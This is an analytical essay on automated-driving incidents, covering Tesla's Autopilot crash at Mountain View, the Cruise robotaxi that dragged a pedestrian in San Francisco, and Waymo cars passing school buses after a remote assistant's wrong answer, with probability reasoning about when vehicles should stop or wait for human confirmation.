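Suppose that the car steers towards the barrier on one trip in ten, and that an attentive driver fails to correct it one time in 100. The chance of a crash is then 1 in 1,000 per trip, or about 18 percent over 200 trips, which is roughly a year of commuting. If the driver is playing a game and misses half of the errors, the chance is 5 percent per trip and about 40 percent over ten trips.

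Huang could have avoided this risk by steering by hand as he approached the barrier and using Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The markings for the exit lane begin 469 metres before the barrier, a distance that a car at the speed limit covers in about 16 seconds.

Successful corrections may not lead a driver to that conclusion. Each one shows that the car makes a dangerous error, which is a reason for caution, but it also gives the driver reason to feel confident about correcting that error. The confidence may feel more justified, since every trip so far has ended safely.

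Successfully correcting the system gives a driver less reason for confidence than it seems to. After ten corrections without a miss, a driver can be 95 percent confident only that they miss fewer than about 26 percent of such errors, and only if they stay as attentive as before. Huang had his hands on the wheel for both of his recorded corrections, so those corrections showed little about how he would respond with his hands off it.

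Mornings without an error can also mislead a driver. The NTSB identified no similar incident on the three days between 19 March and the crash. But if the car made the error on one trip in ten, three trips in a row without it would happen 73 percent of the time, so those days didn't show that the problem had gone away.

Nobody knows how Huang weighed any of this. The NTSB wrote that he relied too much on Autopilot, but his text message suggests that he took the problem seriously. He may have believed that he would always catch the error, which would be a mistake in Reason's terms. Or he may have intended to watch the car at the junction and lost track of where he was, which would be a lapse. A better understanding of the odds could correct the mistake but would do little to prevent the lapse. To prevent a lapse, a driver needs a cue at the right moment or a habit of switching Autopilot off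 well before the junction.

### Why an error tied to one place is different

A driver can guard against random errors only by watching the road all the time or by giving up the system. If an error recurs at one place, the driver can also switch the system off there. The location makes the error easier to remember, because a landmark such as an overpass can serve as a cue.

However, the location may not be the real cause. KQED quotes the family's lawyer as writing that the car veered "in the mornings when he went to work". The low sun might explain that, but Huang normally drove south past the barrier only in the mornings, so he could not have distinguished the sun's effect from that of the faded line. If the line was the cause, the car might veer at any other exit with worn markings. A cautious driver would therefore have steered by hand at similar junctions too, at least until they knew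 more.

The car could also have warned him. It recorded both corrections, and a system that stored their positions could have alerted him, or other Tesla drivers, on the approach to the junction. Drivers override Autopilot for many harmless reasons, such as changing lanes early, so the system would need several similar corrections at one spot before warning anyone. When the NTSB asked Tesla for studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, the company's lawyer replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits."

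A later case suggests that manufacturers can address errors that recur at a particular place. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), it described several red-light incidents at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and said Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

### Probable cause and recommendations

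The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore area because of its limitations, and Huang not responding because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB had listed the operator's inattention first and left the software's errors out of the probable cause.

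The NTSB made nine new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to test collision avoidance systems against common obstacles such as barriers, to examine whether foreseeable misuse made Autopilot unreasonably dangerous, and to work with SAE to develop driver monitoring standards and then require them. It also asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while a vehicle is moving, and Apple, Huang's employer, to ban its staff from using phones while driving. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the NTSB's findings, likewise calls for minimum requirements for how such systems interact with drivers.

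The NTSB also repeated two recommendations it had made to Tesla in 2017, to better detect whether the driver is engaged and to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The first addresses this crash, because a camera that tracked Huang's eyes might have detected that he was looking at his phone. The second would have helped less if Tesla had limited Autopilot by type of road, because Highway 101 is a divided highway without cross traffic, the kind of road Tesla designed Autopilot for. Only a limit based on the state of the lane markings could have switched Autopilot off at the junction.

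None of the new recommendations deals with a driver who already knows about a recurring error. Board member Michael Graham came close to the problem at the meeting on the crash when he said that the consumer had in effect become "a test driver" without any training, as ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* reports. Uber's operator in Tempe could at least report the car's errors to her employer.

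### Tesla's position and its safety figures

Tesla told the NTSB that the driver decides where it is acceptable to use Autopilot, and that the system is safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the system's limits. Drivers also had to accept an on-screen notice not to use the steering feature where lane markings were faded. Huang had been told to keep his hands on the wheel, according to his wife, and he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time.

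Huang's case supports Tesla's position in one respect, since he knew more about this error than any manual could have told him. But that knowledge did not keep him attentive, which shows why the NTSB rejected Tesla's position. The NTSB argued that a system that depends on drivers being attentive at all times is "designed to fail", because the manufacturer can foresee that they won't be.

Tesla also argues, as in a statement to Fortune (2019), that drivers are safer with Autopilot than without it. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported about one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per million miles without it. These figures do not compare similar driving, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, and they may take over when a crash is more likely.

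The figures also measure the driver and the car together. Huang's trips on 27 February and 19 March would both count as miles without a crash, even though the car steered towards a barrier. A low crash rate may therefore mean that the car seldom errs or that drivers usually correct its errors. Someone deciding whether to look away from the road needs to know which.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those with Autopilot, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

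When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The Mountain View crash fits that description. On the same day, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had gone far enough, because crashes had continued after the update and drivers could reverse part of it.

The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* also describes deficiencies in how Ford implemented its own system, which the NTSB examined after a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024.

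### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also drive on city streets and through junctions, but the driver must still watch the road. The October 2025 investigation covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency report. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

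In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into sun glare, fog and dust. In March 2026 the agency raised it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, a step that often comes last before a recall. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one fatal and two with injuries, and was examining six more, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026).

FSD is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and alert the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. An alert that late leaves the driver no time to take over. Tesla updated the detection software after the fatal crash, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

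An attentive driver could have done more at Mountain View than in these cases, because Huang had nearly six seconds and a clear view of the barrier. In fog or glare, the driver may not see the hazard much sooner than the cameras detect it, so it is better to take over when visibility begins to fall, which the driver can often notice without help from the car.

Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

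It can also be hard to tell whether the system or the driver erred. In July 2026, the NTSB confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in another fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A driver may override the system to try to correct its error, or may cause the crash by wrongly overriding it.

### The Benavides verdict

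An override was also central to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached for it while keeping his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car drove past the end of the road at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

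Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that the company had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had not done enough to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

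The jury therefore found the driver mostly responsible but did not accept that this cleared the manufacturer. Its verdict does not bind other courts, and no jury has applied the same reasoning to the Mountain View crash, because Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, shortly before the trial. That trial might have tested how much responsibility a driver bears for continuing to use a system after correcting the same error.

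## A vehicle that moved on after a collision: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and drove off again about a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. The car was empty, and its software set it moving again without human approval.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), which contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) says that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.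 *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The two documents' findings against Cruise are therefore the easiest to believe.

### Two collisions in three seconds

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

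| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk; the Cruise car is accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking; the Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is about 6.5 m from the point where it will hit her |
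| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins another stop |
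| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time |

The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's route and did not check whether the two might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

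Whether the Cruise car could have avoided her is in dispute. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. But it also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile. Koopman relies on the first to argue that the car had enough time. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

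There is no such dispute about what happened next. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Even the distracted operator in Tempe braked 0.7 seconds after hitting the pedestrian.

### Why the car moved again

After detecting contact, Cruise's software estimated how likely an injury was and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. For the more serious collisions, the car made an emergency stop. For some less serious ones, it made an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road, away from traffic. Cruise intended this stop to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

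The software used the object's tracked position just before the impact to work out which side of the car had made contact. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and directed the car to pull over.

A second error then made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to reject that position. The car would apparently have stayed still if either the diagnosis or the map had been correct.

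After a collision, the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. It therefore did not need to recognise the object it hit as a pedestrian to be cautious, but it still moved the car.

After two cars scrape each other, clearing the lane reduces the risk of another crash and lets traffic pass. But a car that has hit a person can move safely only if the person is out of its path, and knowing which side of the car was hit is not enough to determine that. A cyclist who hits the side of a car, for example, may fall in front of its rear wheels. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous.

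The car also received evidence that its diagnosis was wrong. Running over the woman activated the anti-lock brakes. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The software stopped the car because it inferred from a mismatch in wheel speeds that the vehicle could no longer drive properly. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres looking for a place to stop. Koopman notes that the response to such a fault slows the car gradually, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

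Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. Under SAE's narrow definition of failure, the system may not have failed. The wrong diagnosis was still a silent error, because the software reported the collision but did not detect its own mistake.

### Whether a person should approve the next movement

Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already moving. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps, according to notes from Cruise's internal review. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person to confirm the account.

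Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes a narrower rule, under which the car waits for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian. That rule would have been enough in San Francisco because the software classified the woman as a vulnerable road user. It would not protect someone whom the software misclassified as part of a vehicle, such as a motorcyclist lying beside a damaged motorcycle. A rule that covers any contact does not depend on that classification, though the car must still detect the contact.

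The main objection to waiting is that it blocks the road. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping in a city lane for one minute does 1 unit of harm, and driving off with someone in the car's path does 10,000. Moving at once is better only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. If the software misjudges the side of an impact one time in 100, and a person is in the car's path in one in ten of those cases, the chance is 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the threshold, so the car should wait.

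Waiting after every contact would probably cause little disruption. The October crash was the first in more than five million miles of driving in which a Cruise car was involved in injuring a pedestrian. If the cars had touched something once every 20,000 miles (an invented rate) and each check had taken two minutes, the checks would have blocked lanes for a little over eight hours in total. Most of those waits would have been unnecessary, but each would have added only a short delay, while a car that starts moving can crush someone within the first second.

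A remote check helps only if the person doing it can tell what happened. Cruise initially classified the crash as minor because its remote staff had described it as a "minor collision", and Koopman found no explanation for that description. The same staff might also have approved the pull-over. A useful procedure would require staff to locate the person who was hit before letting the car move, and to keep the car stationary if the cameras could not show where that person was.

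In notes for a meeting with regulators, a Cruise manager linked the pull-over to the remote staff's "minor collision" label. The label could not have caused it, because the car began moving before any of the staff could have assessed the crash.

Remote staff also need to call for help. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency services, and a bystander called them. Responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and told the remote assistant, through the car's communication system, to keep the car where it was.

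Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. A safety driver may miss a hazard ahead, as in Tempe, but noticing that the car has just run over someone takes much less vigilance. However, a taxi with a paid driver on board loses much of its commercial purpose.

### Letting the other cars continue

The next day, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the whole fleet until they had a quick fix that would help the software detect pedestrians under or just beyond the area closest to the vehicle. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

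Cruise's overall record was the wrong evidence for judging this fault. Millions of miles without a similar crash suggest that people seldom end up on the ground in front of a car, but they are almost no help in predicting what the software does when someone is there. The software had responded badly in the one known case, and other cars running it could be expected to make the same mistake. If Cruise could have quickly disabled the pull-over after collisions, doing so would have addressed the danger without taking every car off the road, though stopped cars would have blocked some lanes.

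Cruise eventually made such a change. According to NHTSA, it filed a recall covering 950 vehicles on 7 November because the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary after the 2 October collision. That claim concerns only one crash, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a collision it misjudged in some other way.

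California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of how the car behaved and partly because, the DMV said, Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting on 3 October that the car had pulled over after the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video to the DMV, probably with connection problems, but that no one pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials began. The firm did not find that employees had deliberately misled regulators.

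Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24 percent of its staff. The company's poor disclosure accounts for much of this reaction, so the severity of the penalties does not measure how bad the software's decision was.

### When vehicles stop and stay

Cruise had reason to keep its cars from blocking traffic. People had complained about its stranded vehicles almost since the service began in summer 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive. Less than two months before the crash, a line of Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly after a collision.

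*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 reported incidents to show that stopping can also create problems. It describes about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in North Beach, clustered in narrow streets, and could not clear the road. San Francisco's transport agency also reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in front of buses, light rail vehicles and streetcars.

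The most serious case they describe happened in Austin, Texas, in 2026. Citing a local news report, they say a robotaxi run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Responders had to steer it away by hand. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Tandon and colleagues do not say how long the robotaxi delayed the crew or whether the delay harmed anyone.

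In another case in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather, as their operator had designed them to do. Some partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp, and police officers moved them. The cars had correctly identified a reason to stop but stopped in poor places, so a better choice of stopping place might have solved the problem, but better diagnosis would not have.

The collection is uneven. Five of the 11 incidents come from a single hearing in California's legislature. The paper labels the North Beach case a court case, but its source is San Francisco's application to have regulators reconsider their approval of Cruise's expansion. The city therefore had an interest in presenting the problem as serious, although news coverage confirms that the cars came to a standstill.

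Not all of the incidents involve a vehicle that stopped when it should have moved. In one, police pulled over a robotaxi for driving without headlights, and it moved forward after the officer walked away. The paper also blames a sudden stop for the harm to a pedestrian pinned under a robotaxi, apparently in the Cruise crash. Exponent's timeline contradicts this, because the car dragged her only after it had stopped and started moving again.

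Tandon and colleagues describe cases in which a stopped vehicle obstructed emergency crews, but they give no rate per mile and no count of the stops that caused no trouble. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report such incidents inconsistently. No one can use the list to calculate whether stopping or moving does more harm overall.

### Which default to choose

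After contact, a car should stay still unless it has good evidence that no one is in its path. If it waits unnecessarily, it can still move a minute later, but it cannot undo driving over someone. The Cruise car should also have treated suddenly losing track of a pedestrian as a reason to wait. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre can minimise risk only if the vehicle considers its surroundings, and a car that has lost track of a person next to it cannot do that reliably.

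A vehicle that has not touched anything should usually move slowly out of the lane before asking for help if it cannot plan a route but can still detect the road around it. If it may no longer detect the road properly, moving is riskier, and how quickly it should stop depends on the traffic and the place, as in the earlier comparison of a side street with a motorway.

| Situation | Default | Reason to depart from it |
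|---|---|---|
| Contact, with someone possibly near or under the car | Stay still and call for help | Responders at the scene ask for a movement, or staying poses a greater immediate danger, such as a fire |
| Contact that appears to involve only another vehicle | Stay still for a brief check, then clear the lane | The check cannot show where everyone is |
| No contact; sensors work but the software cannot continue the trip | Move slowly to a place that leaves the road clear | No such place is within reach |
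| No contact; sensors may be unreliable | Slow down and stop with warning lights on | A person can take over, or the place is too dangerous for a stop |

These defaults follow from the cases and from the reasoning about downsides, but nobody has tested them against each other on the road. The second row is the hardest to apply, because the Cruise car misclassified a serious collision as a less serious one. The software's confidence is not enough to release the car, so the check needs a separate source of information, such as a remote assistant or sensors that cover the space under the vehicle.

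In the earlier calculation, the car should wait when there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is in its path. But if the car is blocking an ambulance and a minute's delay does 1,000 units of harm, it should move whenever that chance is below about 1 in 10, so at 1 in 1,000 it should go. If a person can check the path in a few seconds, doing that is better than moving blindly or waiting the full minute.

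Responders standing beside a stopped car may be the people best placed to check whether it should move. They needed a car to stay still in San Francisco and to move in Austin, so they should be able to do either without a long exchange with a remote centre. Tandon and colleagues propose training vehicles to interpret gestures and spoken instructions. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or an obstructed view could make it less reliable, and a vehicle would also need to determine whether the person signalling had the authority to direct it. Until vehicles can do this dependably, responders need a simple physical way to immobilise the car or move it themselves.

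## Vehicles that ask a remote human: a wrong answer in Austin and late answers in San Francisco

The Cruise car in San Francisco drove off before anyone could assess the crash. Other driverless cars ask a remote assistant when the software is unsure, so a person can catch an error before the car acts on it. This fails if the answer is wrong or too late. In January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer about a school bus, and the car drove past the bus. About three weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had caused so many Waymo cars to request confirmation at once that the answers came late.

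### How a vehicle puts a question to a person

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car whose software cannot determine which lane is closed at roadworks because the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question about the cones to a remote assistant, who can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and see a 3D drawing of what the software has detected.

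The assistant may answer the question, request a particular lane, or propose a path. The software evaluates that input alongside its own sensor data and determines whether to act on it. If the car stops and cannot continue, Waymo may send someone to retrieve it.

Seven companies gave more detail in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries should be able to cope without an answer, for example by pulling safely off the motorway. May Mobility's assistants can suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the vehicle proposes, and German law also provides for this arrangement.

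Waymo told Markey in a letter that it assigns each question to an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant then returns to a general pool and does not keep watching the car. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The software may also send a question as an extra check when it could confidently proceed without help.

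The companies all told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can do this most easily when the advice is a path. Waymo describes a car that delayed following an assistant's proposed path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. A factual answer is harder to check. If the software requests help because it cannot determine whether lights are flashing, it has little evidence for rejecting the assistant's answer.

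### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west through Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, and no barrier divided the two directions of traffic. The NTSB describes what happened next in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

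An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars heading west then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth car passed the bus, heading east in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, with no crash or injuries.

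The software was right to stop the car, and the assistant's answer was wrong. The NTSB has not said why the assistant gave that answer, what pictures the assistant saw, how long the assistant looked at them, or whether the screen offered any reply besides yes and no, so any explanation is an inference.

The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions. "No" would be correct if the vehicle were not a school bus or if it were a school bus with its signals off, and the software could not determine from that answer which the assistant meant. An assistant who was unsure might also have chosen "No" if the only alternative was "Yes".

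"Active signals" is ambiguous too, since some people may think only of the lights, not the stop arms. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so they could look switched off at a brief glance or in a frozen picture. Rewinding the footage would help, but it takes time, and Waymo judges its assistants on handling time as well as correctness.

A better prompt might have separate questions for whether any red light has flashed in the last few seconds and whether a stop arm is out. It could also include "cannot tell" as an answer, which would keep the car where it is. Nobody has published a test of such a prompt. Waymo says it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training. If the prompt's wording caused the mistake, these steps would not prevent another one, because other assistants would receive the same prompt.

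Four drivers had already passed the bus, and if the assistant saw them, they may also have made stopping seem unnecessary. Their passing would have been weak evidence, because American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The Waymo car may in turn have encouraged the driver behind it to pass. The NTSB has drawn neither conclusion.

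*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) raises two other possible causes: the assistant may not have had a US driving licence, or a slow connection may have delivered outdated pictures. Neither fits the known facts well. The assistant was in Michigan, while the assistants Waymo allows to work without a US licence are in the Philippines. The prompt was also about what was visible, not what the law required.

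Waymo says that data typically takes about 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and its US centres. The pictures would probably have had to be several seconds old to show the bus before its signals came on, since the Waymo car had already stopped and other cars had passed in the meantime. A fault could have caused such a delay, but the NTSB has not reported one.

### Whether the car should have accepted the answer

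The car had stopped before its software sent the question, so the software presumably had some evidence that the signals were active. Bayes' rule shows how much a "No" should have lowered the estimated probability that they were.

Suppose the software estimated a 90 percent chance that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. In 1,000 similar situations, the signals would be active in 900, and assistants would wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. The signals would be off in the other 100, and assistants would correctly answer "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16 percent, would be wrong.

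If waiting needlessly does 1 unit of harm and passing a bus with active signals does 1,000 on average, the car should pass only when the chance of active signals is below about 1 in 1,000. The 16 percent chance is far above that. Even if the software had initially put the chance at 10 percent and stopped only as a precaution, a "No" would leave it at about 0.2 percent, twice the threshold. If the initial chance was 90 percent, a single "No" would be enough only if assistants gave that answer wrongly at most about once in every 9,000 cases where the signals were active.

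Asking a second assistant would not help enough. Even if the two made mistakes independently, two "No" answers would reduce the chance from 90 percent to about 0.4 percent, which is still too high. They would also see the same pictures, so one dark frame could mislead both.

The car could have gotten better evidence by waiting, because the stop arms fold in when the bus has finished loading. It could have stayed until its own cameras showed the arms folded or the bus moved off. An assistant's "Yes" could keep the car stopped, but a "No" would release it only if the camera images supported that answer.

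The drawback is that the car might then wait indefinitely behind a broken-down bus whose lights are stuck on, and remote assistance exists partly to resolve such cases. After a minute or two, Waymo could pass the question to more senior staff who have time to watch the scene.

None of these probabilities comes from Waymo, which has not published how its software weighs an assistant's answer. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The incident does show that the assurance has limits, because the software did not reject a false statement about the bus, although it may still have been able to avoid a child who ran into the road.

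### The recall and later incidents

Waymo had recalled its software over how its cars responded to school buses a month before the Austin incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after television footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) begins on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 km/h (5 mph) for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded.

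The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car that had yielded to a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. As with Cruise's pull-over, a rule against blocking traffic made a car move when it should have stayed still.

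Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November, and on 10 December it notified NHTSA of the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The January incident differed because the software sent a question to a person before it moved the car. The NTSB has not said whether Waymo added that step in the update.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road. By 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Atlanta's public schools knew of six more cases. Two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, the Austin district reported another, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

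In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA reports in *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) that most of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but we can't tell from this whether violations became more frequent, because Waymo's mileage was growing and the agency has not published a rate per mile or per bus.

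Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but schools close for the summer, and Waymo receives a citation only if someone notices the violation. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stationary cars. She had minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 27 km/h (17 mph), and it braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately. An assistant at the same centre in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

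That sequence is safer than Cruise's, because the car moved only after a person had assessed the scene and the girl had walked to the kerb. But Waymo told Markey that its software is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms the collision. The company did not explain when the car should wait instead.

### Whether to keep the cars running

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when pupils travel, until the company could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

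Waymo also says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, and that the school bus problem has caused no injuries. Two independent analyses support its claim that its cars are safer than human drivers overall, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that Waymo should have done more. He counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses is ten times worse than that of human drivers. A person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, he writes, while Waymo faced no visible penalty from state regulators. He suggests Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. He wrote this before the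 NTSB published its preliminary findings, so he does not discuss the remote assistant's answer.

Waymo and Koopman contradict each other about how the cars compare with human drivers around school buses. A fair test would use the same cameras to count violations per encounter with a loading bus for both the cars and human drivers. Neither Peña's statement nor Koopman's post includes such a count. Koopman also points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta reports depend on people who happen to see a violation. Citations alone therefore don't show how cities compare.

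Waymo's overall safety record, like Cruise's, is weak evidence about this fault, because few of Waymo's miles involve a loading school bus. But the record is relevant to the harm a shutdown could do. If people switched from Waymo to human-driven cars, and those cars crash more often, the shutdown would cause some injuries.

The district's request covered more than eight hours of each school day. Keeping the cars away from streets where buses were loading would have addressed the same danger with less disruption, if Waymo could get reliable bus locations. Without them, the case for a temporary halt was stronger, because the violations had continued after the company announced a fix.

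### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

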